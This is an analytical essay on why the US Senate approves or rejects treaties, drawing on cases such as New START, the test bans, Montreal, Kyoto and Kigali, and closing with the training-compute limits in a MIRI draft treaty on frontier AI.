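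Suppose the United States and a rival are negotiating over how much to cut the American arsenal. Fifty-one senators would accept a cut of up to 40 percent, but only a cut of 25 percent or less would win 67 votes. If the rival insists on at least 20 percent, a simple majority rule would allow any cut from 20 to 40 percent, while the two-thirds rule allows only 20 to 25. The two-thirds rule helps the American negotiators here, because they can truthfully say that the Senate would reject a larger cut. But if the rival insists on at least 30 percent, the two-thirds rule blocks a deal that a majority of senators would accept.

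American negotiators have used the need for Senate approval as leverage. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept any treaty. The Byrd-Hagel resolution let American negotiators at Kyoto give a similar warning, but China would not change its position, and the Clinton administration signed a treaty the Senate would not have approved.

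A government that signs a treaty and then cannot get it approved breaks its word without meaning to, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Other governments learn to expect this. John Bellinger, a former legal adviser to the State Department, said in 2010 that America's negotiating partners had no confidence that a controversial treaty would get through the Senate. Kelley and Pevehouse think such doubts may cancel the bargaining advantage, because a government that expects the Senate to refuse has little reason to make concessions.

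The win-set also depends on what people would lose without an agreement. Putnam argued that the less they would lose, the fewer agreements they will accept. He expected large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements for this reason. A distant threat has the same effect because rejecting the treaty does no immediate harm.

### Competing for the Senate's time

A treaty can also fail when more than two-thirds of the Senate would approve it. The Convention on the Law of the Sea has been before the Senate since 1994 and has at times had that much support. As a senator, Barack Obama joined a letter urging George W. Bush to submit the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, but six years into his own presidency he had still not submitted it.

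Kelley and Pevehouse explain why little-noticed treaties stall by opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the Senate could have done with the time. Senate rules let a few members prolong debate on a treaty they cannot defeat. The leadership can hold a vote to cut off debate, but that also takes floor time, which leaders prefer to use for bills that voters will notice. Presidents similarly weigh whether to use their influence with Congress on a treaty or on something else. In 1995 Jesse Helms and 26 co-sponsors introduced a resolution urging Clinton not to submit the Convention on the Rights of the Child. They were seven short of the 34 needed to block it, but they could threaten him with a long and distracting fight.

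To test the idea, Kelley and Pevehouse listed 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that needed the Senate's consent. Presidents had submitted 320 of them, after an average of 1.8 years, and the Senate took another two years on average to approve those. About a quarter of the signed treaties never completed the process. Kelley and Pevehouse then used survival models, which analyze how long it takes for something to happen, to estimate what lengthened each wait between 1967 and 2008.

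Kelley and Pevehouse found that presidents took longer to submit treaties when their party held more seats in Congress, which suggests that treaties don't fail only for lack of votes. The wait was about 25 percent longer for each typical step up in the party's share of seats (one standard deviation), and it was also longer when the president was popular. Kelley and Pevehouse conclude that a president with a friendly Congress uses it to pass domestic laws. The difference is modest in the raw figures. Presidents whose party had a majority submitted about 16 percent of the waiting treaties each year, compared with 20 percent for other presidents.

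Once a treaty reached the Senate, it moved about 40 percent more slowly in years without a presidential election, when there is more domestic legislation to pass. A treaty that required new American laws also took about 40 percent longer, and this effect grew with the size of the president's party. Either delay would add about ten months to the average two-year wait. Kelley and Pevehouse's figure of six extra years is for a human rights treaty, the slowest kind.

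The Senate approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years, 5.5 in midterm years and 4.2 in the others. Their data don't establish why. Treaties that the committee has reported go back to it when a Congress ends, which gives leaders another reason to clear them in an election year. But midterm years also end a Congress, so this can only be part of the explanation. Opposition also matters, because in the models treaties waited considerably longer under a more conservative chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, as Helms's career would suggest.

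Competing priorities may help explain why the test ban did not return to the Senate in 2009 or 2010. Obama's large Senate majority was also his chance to pass a health-care law, and he wanted another arms treaty more.

### Why some presidents pay more

Arms control adds a difficulty that depends on who is president. An old saying holds that only Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could have opened relations with communist China, because nobody suspected him of being soft. Kreps and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model of treaty votes. Each politician judges military spending by the formula

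U = (1 − m) + g · m/(m + f)

Here m is the share of its resources the country spends on its military, and f is the rival's share. The first term is what remains for everything else, and the fraction is the country's influence relative to its rival. g measures how much the politician cares about that influence, so it is high for hawks and low for doves.

Suppose both countries spend 10 percent and a treaty would cut each to 7.5. A hawkish senator with a g of 0.9 gains 0.025 from the treaty if the rival complies and loses 0.039 if it cheats. She should vote yes only if she thinks compliance is more than about 61 percent likely. A dovish president with a g of 0.225 also gains 0.025 if the rival complies, and still gains 0.009 if it cheats, because he wanted to spend less anyway. He would sign either way, so the senator can't learn from his signature whether the rival can be trusted. She can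 learn something from a hawkish president's signature, because he would not sign a treaty he expected the rival to break.

A dovish president can solve this problem by winning over a hawkish senator who knows the subject and has seen the same intelligence. This senator, the "endorser" in the model, will want something in return. The president can offer a side payment, which in arms control usually means more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't restrict. Other senators can trust the endorsement even if they know about the side payment, because the endorser would have demanded far more to support a dangerous treaty. Kreps and colleagues use the term "ratification premium" for the extra concessions that dovish presidents make.

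They compared two pairs of similar treaties with Moscow. In each pair, a Republican president had signed one treaty and a Democrat the other.

| Treaty | President | What the president conceded | Outcome in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | Submarine and bomber programmes that he already wanted | Approved, 88 to 2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Growth in defence spending of about 4 percent | No vote |
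| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush | Very little | Approved unanimously |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | About $85 billion for nuclear modernisation over ten years | Approved, 71 to 26 |

Carter looked to Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat with a reputation as a defence expert, to endorse the treaty. In the summer of 1979 Nunn asked for defence spending to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent in real terms, more than the 3 percent Carter had proposed. Carter resisted for months, then announced about 4 percent on 12 December, which did not satisfy Nunn. Two weeks later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on a vote. Dan Caldwell, a historian of the treaty, thinks it would have passed if the vote had been held in August.

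Four cases cannot prove the model, and in each pair the Democratic president also faced a more hostile Moscow. Soviet conduct worsened throughout 1979, and Russia invaded Georgia in 2008. Still, it is hard to explain the difference in Senate opposition to SORT and New START by the treaties' terms. SORT relied on an older treaty's inspection system, and John Kerry, then a Democratic senator, called it as flimsy a treaty as the Senate had ever considered. New START had a newly negotiated inspection system and similar limits, 1,550 deployed warheads against SORT's 1,700 to 2,200, yet 26 senators voted against it.

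### What New START cost

The Democrats held 57 seats for most of the debate, so Obama needed at least nine Republicans. They looked to Jon Kyl for guidance, who had organised the votes against the test ban and was now the second-ranking Republican in the Senate. Administration officials contacted him at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010.

Kyl wanted money to modernise the nuclear arsenal. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion for this over ten years. After the Republicans made large gains in the midterm elections that November, he added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion. He agreed that some modernisation was necessary but said the sum was more than he would otherwise have chosen. He also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defence.

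Kyl withdrew his support anyway. Obama kept the offer of money in place and won the endorsement of Bob Corker, a Republican from Tennessee. Secretaries of state from the previous five Republican administrations published an article in favour of the treaty. The Senate approved it on 22 December with the votes of 13 Republicans, though Kyl voted no.

Kreps and colleagues believe that the money and the endorsements together decided the Senate vote. Another explanation is timing. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) argues that voting after the midterms, while the outgoing Senate was still in session, gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support the treaty. That article puts the margin at four votes, based on the 67 needed when every senator votes. Because three senators were absent, only 65 votes were needed, and the treaty would still have passed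 if six supporters had switched sides.

If the vote had come a few weeks later, the treaty would have failed without new converts, even with the money and Corker's endorsement. From January the Democrats would have only 53 seats, and three of the 13 Republicans who voted yes were leaving the Senate. That would have left 63 votes, short of the two-thirds required.

The money may also have won votes more directly than the model suggests. Kreps and colleagues assume that only the endorser benefits from a side payment. But the Oak Ridge plant, which makes uranium parts for warheads, is in Tennessee, and both Tennessee senators voted for the treaty. One of them, Lamar Alexander, had said of Kyl, "when he talks, we listen", but Kyl voted against it.

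A side payment can also cancel some of what a treaty achieves, because cuts in the weapons it covers come with increases elsewhere. New START expired in February 2026, but the modernisation has continued. The president cannot guarantee the payment either, because Congress controls spending. For 2012, Congress approved less money for the weapons laboratories and factories than Obama had requested.

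This kind of bargain suits arms control better than climate policy. A few defence specialists can speak for many senators, and more spending on weapons looks prudent. A president trying to save Kyoto would have had to satisfy unions, manufacturers and farmers, and no single senator could have spoken for all of them.

### Party polarisation and the decline of treaties

As the parties move apart, a Democratic president looks more dovish to the senator whose vote decides the outcome. In the model, the president must then offer a larger side payment, and the Senate will accept only smaller arms cuts. The opposition may also gain simply by denying the president a success. Kreps and colleagues show that a senator who opposes a treaty for party advantage behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator who opposes it on principle, so we can't tell from the vote alone whether politics or the merits defeated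 the test ban.

Presidents can respond by avoiding the Senate. Peake, Krutz and Hughes (2012), in *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making*, found that in his first three years in office Obama made about as many executive agreements as earlier presidents but used treaties far less often, even though his own party controlled the Senate. Using regression analysis and a case study of New START, they concluded that polarisation, including conservatives' tendency to oppose significant treaties, had influenced his choice. He later joined the Paris Agreement without submitting it to the Senate.

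Another explanation is opportunity cost, since a president with a Senate majority has better uses for it than treaties. The explanations are compatible, because polarisation increases the number of senators who will fight a treaty, and their opposition makes it take more time. The decline began before Obama. Kelley and Pevehouse count at least four multilateral treaties signed every year from 1967 to 2003, then three years with only one, and none in 2008, when Bush was president.

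### Whether obscurity helps

Low salience does not always keep a treaty from passing. The Senate approves most of the treaties it votes on without controversy, often by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Between 1967 and 2011, 88 percent of the treaties with a single country that presidents submitted were of five routine kinds, such as tax and extradition treaties. The Senate saves time by approving several of these together. Putnam also argues that publicity can hurt a treaty because it tends to draw in people who do not mind if the talks fail, as happened over the Panama Canal. Woodrow Wilson toured the country in 1919 to win public support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate rejected it.

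The usual reply is that obscurity helps only when a treaty costs little and has no organised opponents. Recent tax treaties support this. They cost little, hardly anybody has heard of them, and the Senate used to pass them routinely. From 2011 Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that they threatened the privacy of Americans' bank records. His objection meant that the leadership would have had to spend floor time on them, which it declined to do for years. When the Senate voted on four of them in July 2019, each had over 90 votes in favour and no more than three against. Few voters would have known about the delay, let alone complained about it.

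The reply does not cover every case, because some cheap treaties stall even with little opposition. Two conventions on hazardous chemicals had the support of committee chairs from both parties but did not reach a vote.

New START is an exception in the other direction, because it passed even though it had organised opponents and most Americans had barely heard of it. Obscurity may have helped, since voters are more likely to notice a treaty than the spending a president promises to get it passed. But New START also had an advantage that the test ban and Kyoto lacked. The previous inspection system had expired in December 2009, and American inspectors could not return to Russian missile bases until a new treaty took effect. Rejecting the treaty would have meant giving up inspections that the country had relied on until the year before.

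## Treaties the Senate approved against distant threats

The Senate has approved several treaties against distant threats by wide margins, so a remote danger is not enough to defeat a treaty. It approved a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1988, the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and the Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases in 2022. It also rejected two well-known treaties, in 1920 and 2012, that had little to do with distant threats.

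### The test ban of 1963

American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed on the partial test ban in only ten days in July 1963, after years of talks had narrowed their differences, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

Some of the danger was immediate. Nuclear tests had scattered radioactive strontium, which scientists were finding in milk and children's teeth, and the Cuban missile crisis was less than a year old. Other dangers were more distant. Any cancers from fallout would take years to appear, and doctors could not tell which ones the tests had caused. President Kennedy had also warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, a forecast that proved far too high.

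The United States gave up little under the treaty. It could still test underground, and it conducted about two-thirds of all its nuclear tests after signing. The treaty also needed no inspectors, because other countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away. Kennedy had wanted to ban underground tests too, but the Americans insisted on at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets offered no more than three. The negotiators therefore left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

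Some powerful senators still opposed the treaty, including John Stennis and Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, according to The Press' *Test-Ban Treaty* (1963), a newspaper report from that September. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, expected a letter from Kennedy to calm senators who feared that the ban would favour Russia. In the letter Kennedy promised to continue underground tests, maintain the weapons laboratories and stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. The military chiefs had made such safeguards a condition of their support. In a speech preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), one senator said that all but one of the witnesses believed the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons.

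The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 16 votes to 1, but Time reported that several senators in the majority had reserved the right to change their minds. Opponents then tried to attach conditions that the Soviets would never have accepted. John Tower of Texas wanted to delay the treaty until the parties had agreed on on-site inspections, and lost by 76 votes to 16, according to Voteview's roll call record, *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129*. Barry Goldwater of Arizona wanted Soviet nuclear weapons and troops out of Cuba first, and lost by 75 to 17.

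The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19, with 25 of the 33 Republicans voting yes. Time's *Foreign Relations* reported nearly three weeks of hearings and eleven days of formal debate. Senators had fixed the hour of the final vote by unanimous consent (U.S. Senate, 1963), as they did for the test ban of 1999, but in 1963 the agreement ended a long debate. In *Statement by the President Following the Senate Vote*, Kennedy (1963) credited the leaders of both parties.

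France and China did not join the treaty, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Senators approved it anyway because the Soviet Union, the rival they worried about, had accepted the same limits.

### A danger to people not yet born

Ozone loss was a more distant threat. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone there screens out ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancers and cataracts. In its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that, without controls, at least half the ozone would be gone by 2100 and 3.7 million more Americans born before 2075 would die of skin cancer. Many of those Americans' parents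 had not yet been born.

Experts also disputed the science for years. An executive at DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". In 1982 members of the American delegation to the ozone talks said they would not have supported banning CFCs in sprays if they had known in 1977 what they knew now. Opinion changed after scientists reported in 1985 that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957.

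In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2007) thinks that the kind of harm mattered too. People could easily picture skin cancer, and they associated it with lying in the sun, which they enjoyed. The threat was distant in time but easy to imagine, and the Antarctic "hole" made it visible. Weber's finding that people neglect dangers they know only from description does not fit this case well, since hardly anyone had suffered from ozone loss.

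Among President Reagan's advisers, the Office of Management and Budget opposed strict controls and the EPA favoured them. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987) was written by Thomas Moore of the Council of Economic Advisers for the officials preparing the decision. Comparing costs and benefits, Moore estimated that a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer, a benefit worth $1,328 billion. It would cost no more than $13 billion, so the benefits were about 100 times the costs. A further cut of 30 percent would save 78,700 more lives, worth $106 billion. Moore assumed that people would not change their behaviour to avoid the sun, but he left out non-fatal cancers and cataracts.

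Five days later, notes for a meeting of the Domestic Policy Council (1987), a group of cabinet officials, described the costs of doing nothing as "potentially enormous". Economic arguments played a significant role in Reagan's decision to lead the international effort, according to *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio, 2003).

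The Senate had already voted 80 to 2 in 1987 to ask Reagan for an immediate freeze on ozone-depleting chemicals, a prompt cut of at least half and their virtual elimination. Negotiators meeting in Montreal that September agreed to halve CFC use by 1998 and to freeze the use of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. The Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March 1988, a day before a panel organised by NASA, the American space agency, released evidence that the ozone loss was getting worse.

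### Substitutes, trade rules and industry support

Americans had made the easiest sacrifices before the negotiations began. After the warnings of 1974, consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in most sprays, and production of the banned sprays fell by nearly 95 percent. Sunstein points out that when the United States first asked for international controls, in 1983, it was asking other countries to adopt a rule Americans already followed. European governments, whose companies still sold CFCs for sprays, objected to the cost and called the science speculative.

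American industry changed its position in 1986. DuPont, which had argued for years against strict controls on CFCs, supported an international freeze that year, apparently because it had made progress on safe substitutes. CFCs were not especially profitable, and DuPont could expect to sell more of the substitutes if every country had to switch. Sunstein says the company's exact reasons remain unclear, but senators did not hear warnings of ruin from industry, as they did when they considered Kyoto.

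Producers also stood to gain from the rules. The EPA proposed to divide the shrinking supply of CFCs among existing producers. Scarcity would raise the price and bring them between $1.9 billion and $7.2 billion by 2000. They spent only about $30 million on research into substitutes in 1987. DeCanio compared the arrangement to a legal cartel and recommended a fee to recover some of the profit, because a company profiting so much from scarce CFCs might be slow to replace them.

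The protocol's trade rules addressed the fear that production would move abroad. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, so a factory could not avoid the limits by moving to one of those countries and exporting back. The protocol would take effect only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The EPA made its own limits depend on ratification. Its head, Lee Thomas, argued that other nations might see no need to join if the United States acted first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

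The Montreal Protocol let developing countries increase their use of CFCs for ten years before they had to halve it over the next ten. It would probably have failed the reciprocity test that the Senate later set for a climate treaty in the Byrd-Hagel resolution, but no senator voted against it. The delay mattered much less than Kyoto's open-ended exemption because developing countries used few CFCs in 1988 and had accepted a binding schedule, and because the trade rules gave countries outside the protocol a reason to join.

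### Sunstein's comparison with Kyoto

Sunstein argues that the United States joined the Montreal Protocol and refused the Kyoto Protocol mainly because of their expected costs and benefits to Americans. He compares estimates of both for each treaty.

| Effect on the United States | Montreal Protocol (1985 dollars) | Kyoto Protocol (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
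| Costs | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Net result | +$3,554 billion | −$313 billion |
| Net result if only the US complied | +$1,352 billion | −$325 billion |

The Montreal figures come from the EPA. Its analysts projected how much ozone would disappear with and without the protocol, estimated the resulting skin cancers and deaths, and multiplied the deaths by a standard value for a statistical life. Other benefits added little to the total. Avoided crop damage from ultraviolet light, for example, was worth at most $28 billion under any of the options they studied. To estimate the costs, engineers priced substitutes and recycling for each product that contained the chemicals. The $21 billion cost estimate assumes that industry would adapt quickly. With slower adaptation, the estimate was $39.5 billion.

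Almost all of the benefit lay far in the future, so its present value depended heavily on the discount rate. The EPA discounted the costs at only 2 percent a year. At that rate, a dollar of benefit in 2100 was worth about 11 cents in 1988, while at 5 percent it was worth less than half a cent. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, they would still have been worth about $72 billion, more than the protocol's costs.

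The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $852 billion if countries could not trade emission permits, $91 billion if the whole world could, and $325 billion if only the industrialised countries could, the case they thought most likely. They expected the protocol to reduce warming by only 0.03 degrees Celsius by 2100 and the United States to suffer less from warming than most other countries, so Americans would gain very little. For the world as a whole, Sunstein calculates benefits of $96 billion and costs of at least $217 billion.

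He argues that officials in both parties had a rough sense that Montreal was a bargain and Kyoto was not, but he does not claim that these numbers are right or that senators consulted them. The dates support his argument better for Montreal than for Kyoto. Moore gave the Reagan administration its favourable comparison ten months before the Senate voted on Montreal. Nordhaus and Boyer published their book in 2000, three years after the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution, and the estimates that senators heard in 1997 came mostly from industry and the unions.

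### What the critics say

Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who was a government official from 1992 to 2001, disputes both the numbers and their influence. Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, argues that nobody can put a meaningful price on events such as a shift in the Gulf Stream, or on damage to cultures and ecosystems. He adds that Kyoto was one step in a series, because developing countries had refused to accept binding limits until rich countries proved they would cut their own emissions. An analysis that stops at Kyoto therefore misses the later cuts the treaty was supposed to bring about.

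Magraw also writes, from his own experience, that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong part in American policy on Kyoto. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation, the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry, and bitter partisanship. When one of his staff asked George W. Bush in 2001 why he would not sign the protocol, which Clinton had already signed, Bush replied that "it wouldn't be cool." Magraw heard this secondhand, in similar accounts from three people who were present.

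Peter Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, and his colleague Terry Dinan accept that national costs and benefits matter, but think Sunstein's benefit figures leave out much of the reason for acting. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), they explain that Nordhaus and Boyer represented catastrophe as a single probability of losing 25 percent of the world's income, then spread the expected loss across countries. This turns an uncertain but enormous loss into a small, certain one. Orszag and Dinan would rather treat emission limits as insurance.

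Their objection could more easily change the verdict on climate policy in general than the verdict on Kyoto. If Kyoto reduced warming by only 0.03 degrees, it would remove little of the risk of catastrophe, however large the loss from a catastrophe would be. Its value would have to come from later agreements. Magraw is right that Sunstein leaves these out, but senators in 1997 had no guarantee that any would follow.

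Critics have disputed the Montreal figures as well. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk* contends that the agency grossly exaggerated the dangers and that nobody had measured the predicted long-term increase in ultraviolet light. It disputes later and higher estimates, of $8 trillion to $32 trillion. The lack of measurements is a weak objection, because the treaty was meant to prevent the increase. The benefits could also be a small fraction of the EPA's estimate and still exceed the costs.

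### How the same leaders let a treaty through in 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids countries to make, keep or use chemical weapons, and allows inspectors into private factories as well as military sites. Such weapons had been used recently, by Iraq against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and by a religious sect that released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. In the Senate, the treaty faced much the same opposition as the test ban would two years later. Trent Lott and Jesse Helms already held the posts they would hold in 1999, and Helms and Jon Kyl argued that rogue states would not join and that inspectors would not catch those who cheated. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

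Supporters had avoided a defeat the year before. The Senate had agreed to vote in September 1996, but Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against the treaty, and Lott canceled the vote at the administration's request. When Clinton's supporters needed a similar postponement in 1999, a few senators refused to consent.

The administration used the time to bargain. Helms wanted to abolish some of the independent foreign-policy agencies, and as the committee was preparing to release the treaty, Clinton announced a plan to merge two of them into the State Department. Negotiators from both sides agreed on 28 conditions, including ones that protected companies' secrets and let soldiers use tear gas in some rescues. Opponents proposed five more that would have kept the United States out of the convention, including one that required Russia to ratify first. The Senate removed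 all five by majority vote. On the last day, Clinton wrote to Lott that he would withdraw from the convention if other members used it to spread chemical weapons technology, and Lott voted yes.

Clinton established the test ban's six safeguards in August 1995, according to the Arms Control Association, largely to satisfy the military and the laboratories. Republican senators had not negotiated them, and the rules of the 1999 debate left little room to negotiate others.

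Republican senators also could not easily dismiss the chemical convention as a Democratic project, because Ronald Reagan's administration had helped negotiate it and George H. W. Bush's had signed it. The armed forces gave up little under it, since Congress had ordered them in 1985 to destroy most of their chemical weapons. Chemical manufacturers supported it because members would restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out.

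The Senate also faced a deadline, because the convention would take effect on 29 April with or without the United States. If the Senate had not approved it by then, the inspectorate would be set up without American officials. The test ban, by contrast, could not take effect in 1999 whatever the Senate did, so senators lost nothing immediate by refusing it.

Twenty-nine Republicans voted for the chemical convention, but only four voted for the test ban. Better bargaining might have won more Republican votes for the test ban, but probably not enough to match the convention. Republicans who doubted that inspectors would catch every violator could still accept a treaty on weapons that the country was already giving up. They were less willing to take the same risk with the nuclear arsenal, on which American defence depended.

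### Kigali, where the danger was the same as Kyoto's

The Kigali Amendment is the best comparison with Kyoto because both address global warming. It limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but many of them trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Governments added them to the Montreal Protocol in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016, and scientists estimated that the phase-down could prevent up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100. That is much more warming than Kyoto was expected to prevent, but the benefit is just as far off.

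The Kigali Amendment again gave China an easier schedule, this time for hydrofluorocarbons. The United States and other rich countries had to start cutting in 2019 and reach a reduction of 85 percent by 2036. China had until 2024 to freeze its use and has until 2045 to cut it by 80 percent, and India's schedule is later still. The Senate approved the amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. It first voted 96 to 0 to add a declaration that China should no longer count as a developing country under the protocol. This let senators record their complaint without demanding that China change its schedule before the United States joined.

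The Kigali Amendment required almost nothing new of Americans, because in December 2020 Congress had passed a law with a similar schedule for cutting HFCs, which Donald Trump signed. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, where companies make replacement chemicals, was one of the law's main sponsors. Manufacturers of air conditioners and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted the treaty because they expected to sell the replacements abroad, and because from 2033 countries in the treaty would stop trading HFCs with countries that had not joined. If senators were refusing climate treaties because the harm was distant, it is hard to explain why so many Republicans voted for this one.

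### Refusals without a distant threat

The Treaty of Versailles was meant to settle a war that had ended only in November 1918. It also created the League of Nations to prevent another. That danger lay in the future, but Americans who had just fought in Europe could easily imagine it. Senators argued mostly about Article X of the League's covenant, in which members promised to protect one another against aggression. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, feared that it would commit American soldiers without a vote of Congress. He drafted 14 reservations, one of which denied any such obligation unless Congress approved.

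Woodrow Wilson refused to accept the Senate's reservations to the Treaty of Versailles and told Democrats to vote against the treaty in that form. In November 1919, the Senate rejected it both with the reservations and without them. In the final vote, in March 1920, 23 of the 35 senators who voted no were Democrats, and the treaty would have passed if seven of them had switched. A president can save a treaty by accepting unwelcome conditions, as Clinton did in 1997.

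The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities involved no threat and little burden. It drew on the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, and its supporters said no American law would have to change. On 4 December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the convention, five votes short of the 66 needed. Dole, by then 89 and using a wheelchair, came to the chamber to support it. Opponents said a United Nations committee might interfere with parents who taught disabled children at home. The committee could only make recommendations, however, and the Senate's resolution limited the convention's effect in American courts.

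Timing also counted against the convention. In September, 36 Republican senators had pledged to oppose any treaty brought up between the November election and the start of the new Congress. The Senate had approved New START during the equivalent period two years earlier. Those 36 senators were enough to block the convention whatever it contained, and only eight Republicans voted for it.

### The cases side by side

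| Treaty | Danger as people saw it | Cost to Americans | Were rivals bound? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, 1919–20 | Another great war, easy to imagine | A possible duty to defend other countries | Yes, if they joined the League | Rejected, finally by 49 to 35 |
| Limited test ban, 1963 | Fallout now, more nuclear states later | Low, since underground tests continued | The Soviet Union was, China was not | Approved, 80 to 19 |
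| Montreal Protocol, 1988 | Skin cancers over a century or more | Low | Yes, poorer countries later | Approved, 83 to 0 |
| Climate convention, 1992 | Warming over decades | Almost none | Nobody had binding limits | Approved without a roll call |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Gas attacks, some very recent | Low | Only those that joined | Approved, 74 to 26 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Warming over decades | Disputed, possibly high | Not China or India | Never submitted |
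| Comprehensive test ban, 1999 | More nuclear states and an ageing arsenal | No more nuclear tests, permanently | Russia and China had signed but not ratified | Rejected, 48 to 51 |
| Disabilities convention, 2012 | None | Almost none | Not relevant | Rejected, 61 to 38 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | Warming over decades | Low, since a law already applied | Yes, China later | Approved, 69 to 27 |

The Senate does not always refuse treaties against distant threats. Four of the nine treaties in the table concerned slow damage to the atmosphere, and the Senate approved three of them. It also rejected treaties when the danger was fresh in memory or when there was no danger at all.

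The table does not refute a narrower claim, that senators won't accept heavy costs now to prevent a distant harm. Every treaty in it that passed either cost little or required what Americans were already doing, so it contains no example of the Senate knowingly making a large sacrifice for later generations. Even the Montreal Protocol, whose benefits were far in the future, was easy to accept because its costs were so low.

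The table also cannot show what caused any result. Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of cost, reciprocity, industry support, party and the president's skill, especially when several of these occurred together. Montreal and Kigali had cheap substitutes, trade rules and willing manufacturers, and Kyoto had none of them, so nobody can tell which of the three mattered most. The cases were also chosen because they are famous. Treaties become famous through dramatic defeat or remarkable success, so these cases are unlike most of the treaties the Senate has approved.

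Comparing countries helps a little. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* examines the United States and Australia, which had not ratified Kyoto, alongside Japan, Russia, Canada and the European Union, which had. The danger and the treaty text were the same for all six, so the paper can look to elections, politicians' own beliefs and political institutions to explain why some ratified and others did not. But this comparison was also possible only because governments had finished negotiating a treaty.

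The Senate's voting record leaves out treaties whose negotiations failed or never started. In 1963 Kennedy gave up a complete test ban before it could reach the Senate, where the dispute over inspections would have continued. The Senate voted 80 to 19 for only the part of the ban that the three governments could agree on and verify from a distance. If presidents usually drop or dilute demanding treaties because they expect the Senate to refuse them, it will mostly vote on less demanding ones, and its record will make it look more willing to act against distant threats than it is.

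## What a frontier AI treaty would ask of the Senate

No government has yet asked its legislature to approve a frontier AI treaty, so any forecast of the Senate's vote has to start from a draft. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to prevent the building of superintelligence (AI substantially better than people at every intellectual task), published a complete draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out an agreement led by the United States and China, which other countries would join. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Governments would probably settle for something milder, but the draft is specific enough to work out who would lose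 by it.

### A ceiling on training

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its answers. More computation has generally produced more capable models. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the computation used in training. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

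| Computation used in training | Rule in the draft | Time needed on 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed | About a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report the code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
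| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

Developers had already passed this ceiling when the draft appeared. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first to pass 10^25, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. Under the agreement, companies could keep running the models they had, but they would not be able to train better ones through the usual large training runs.

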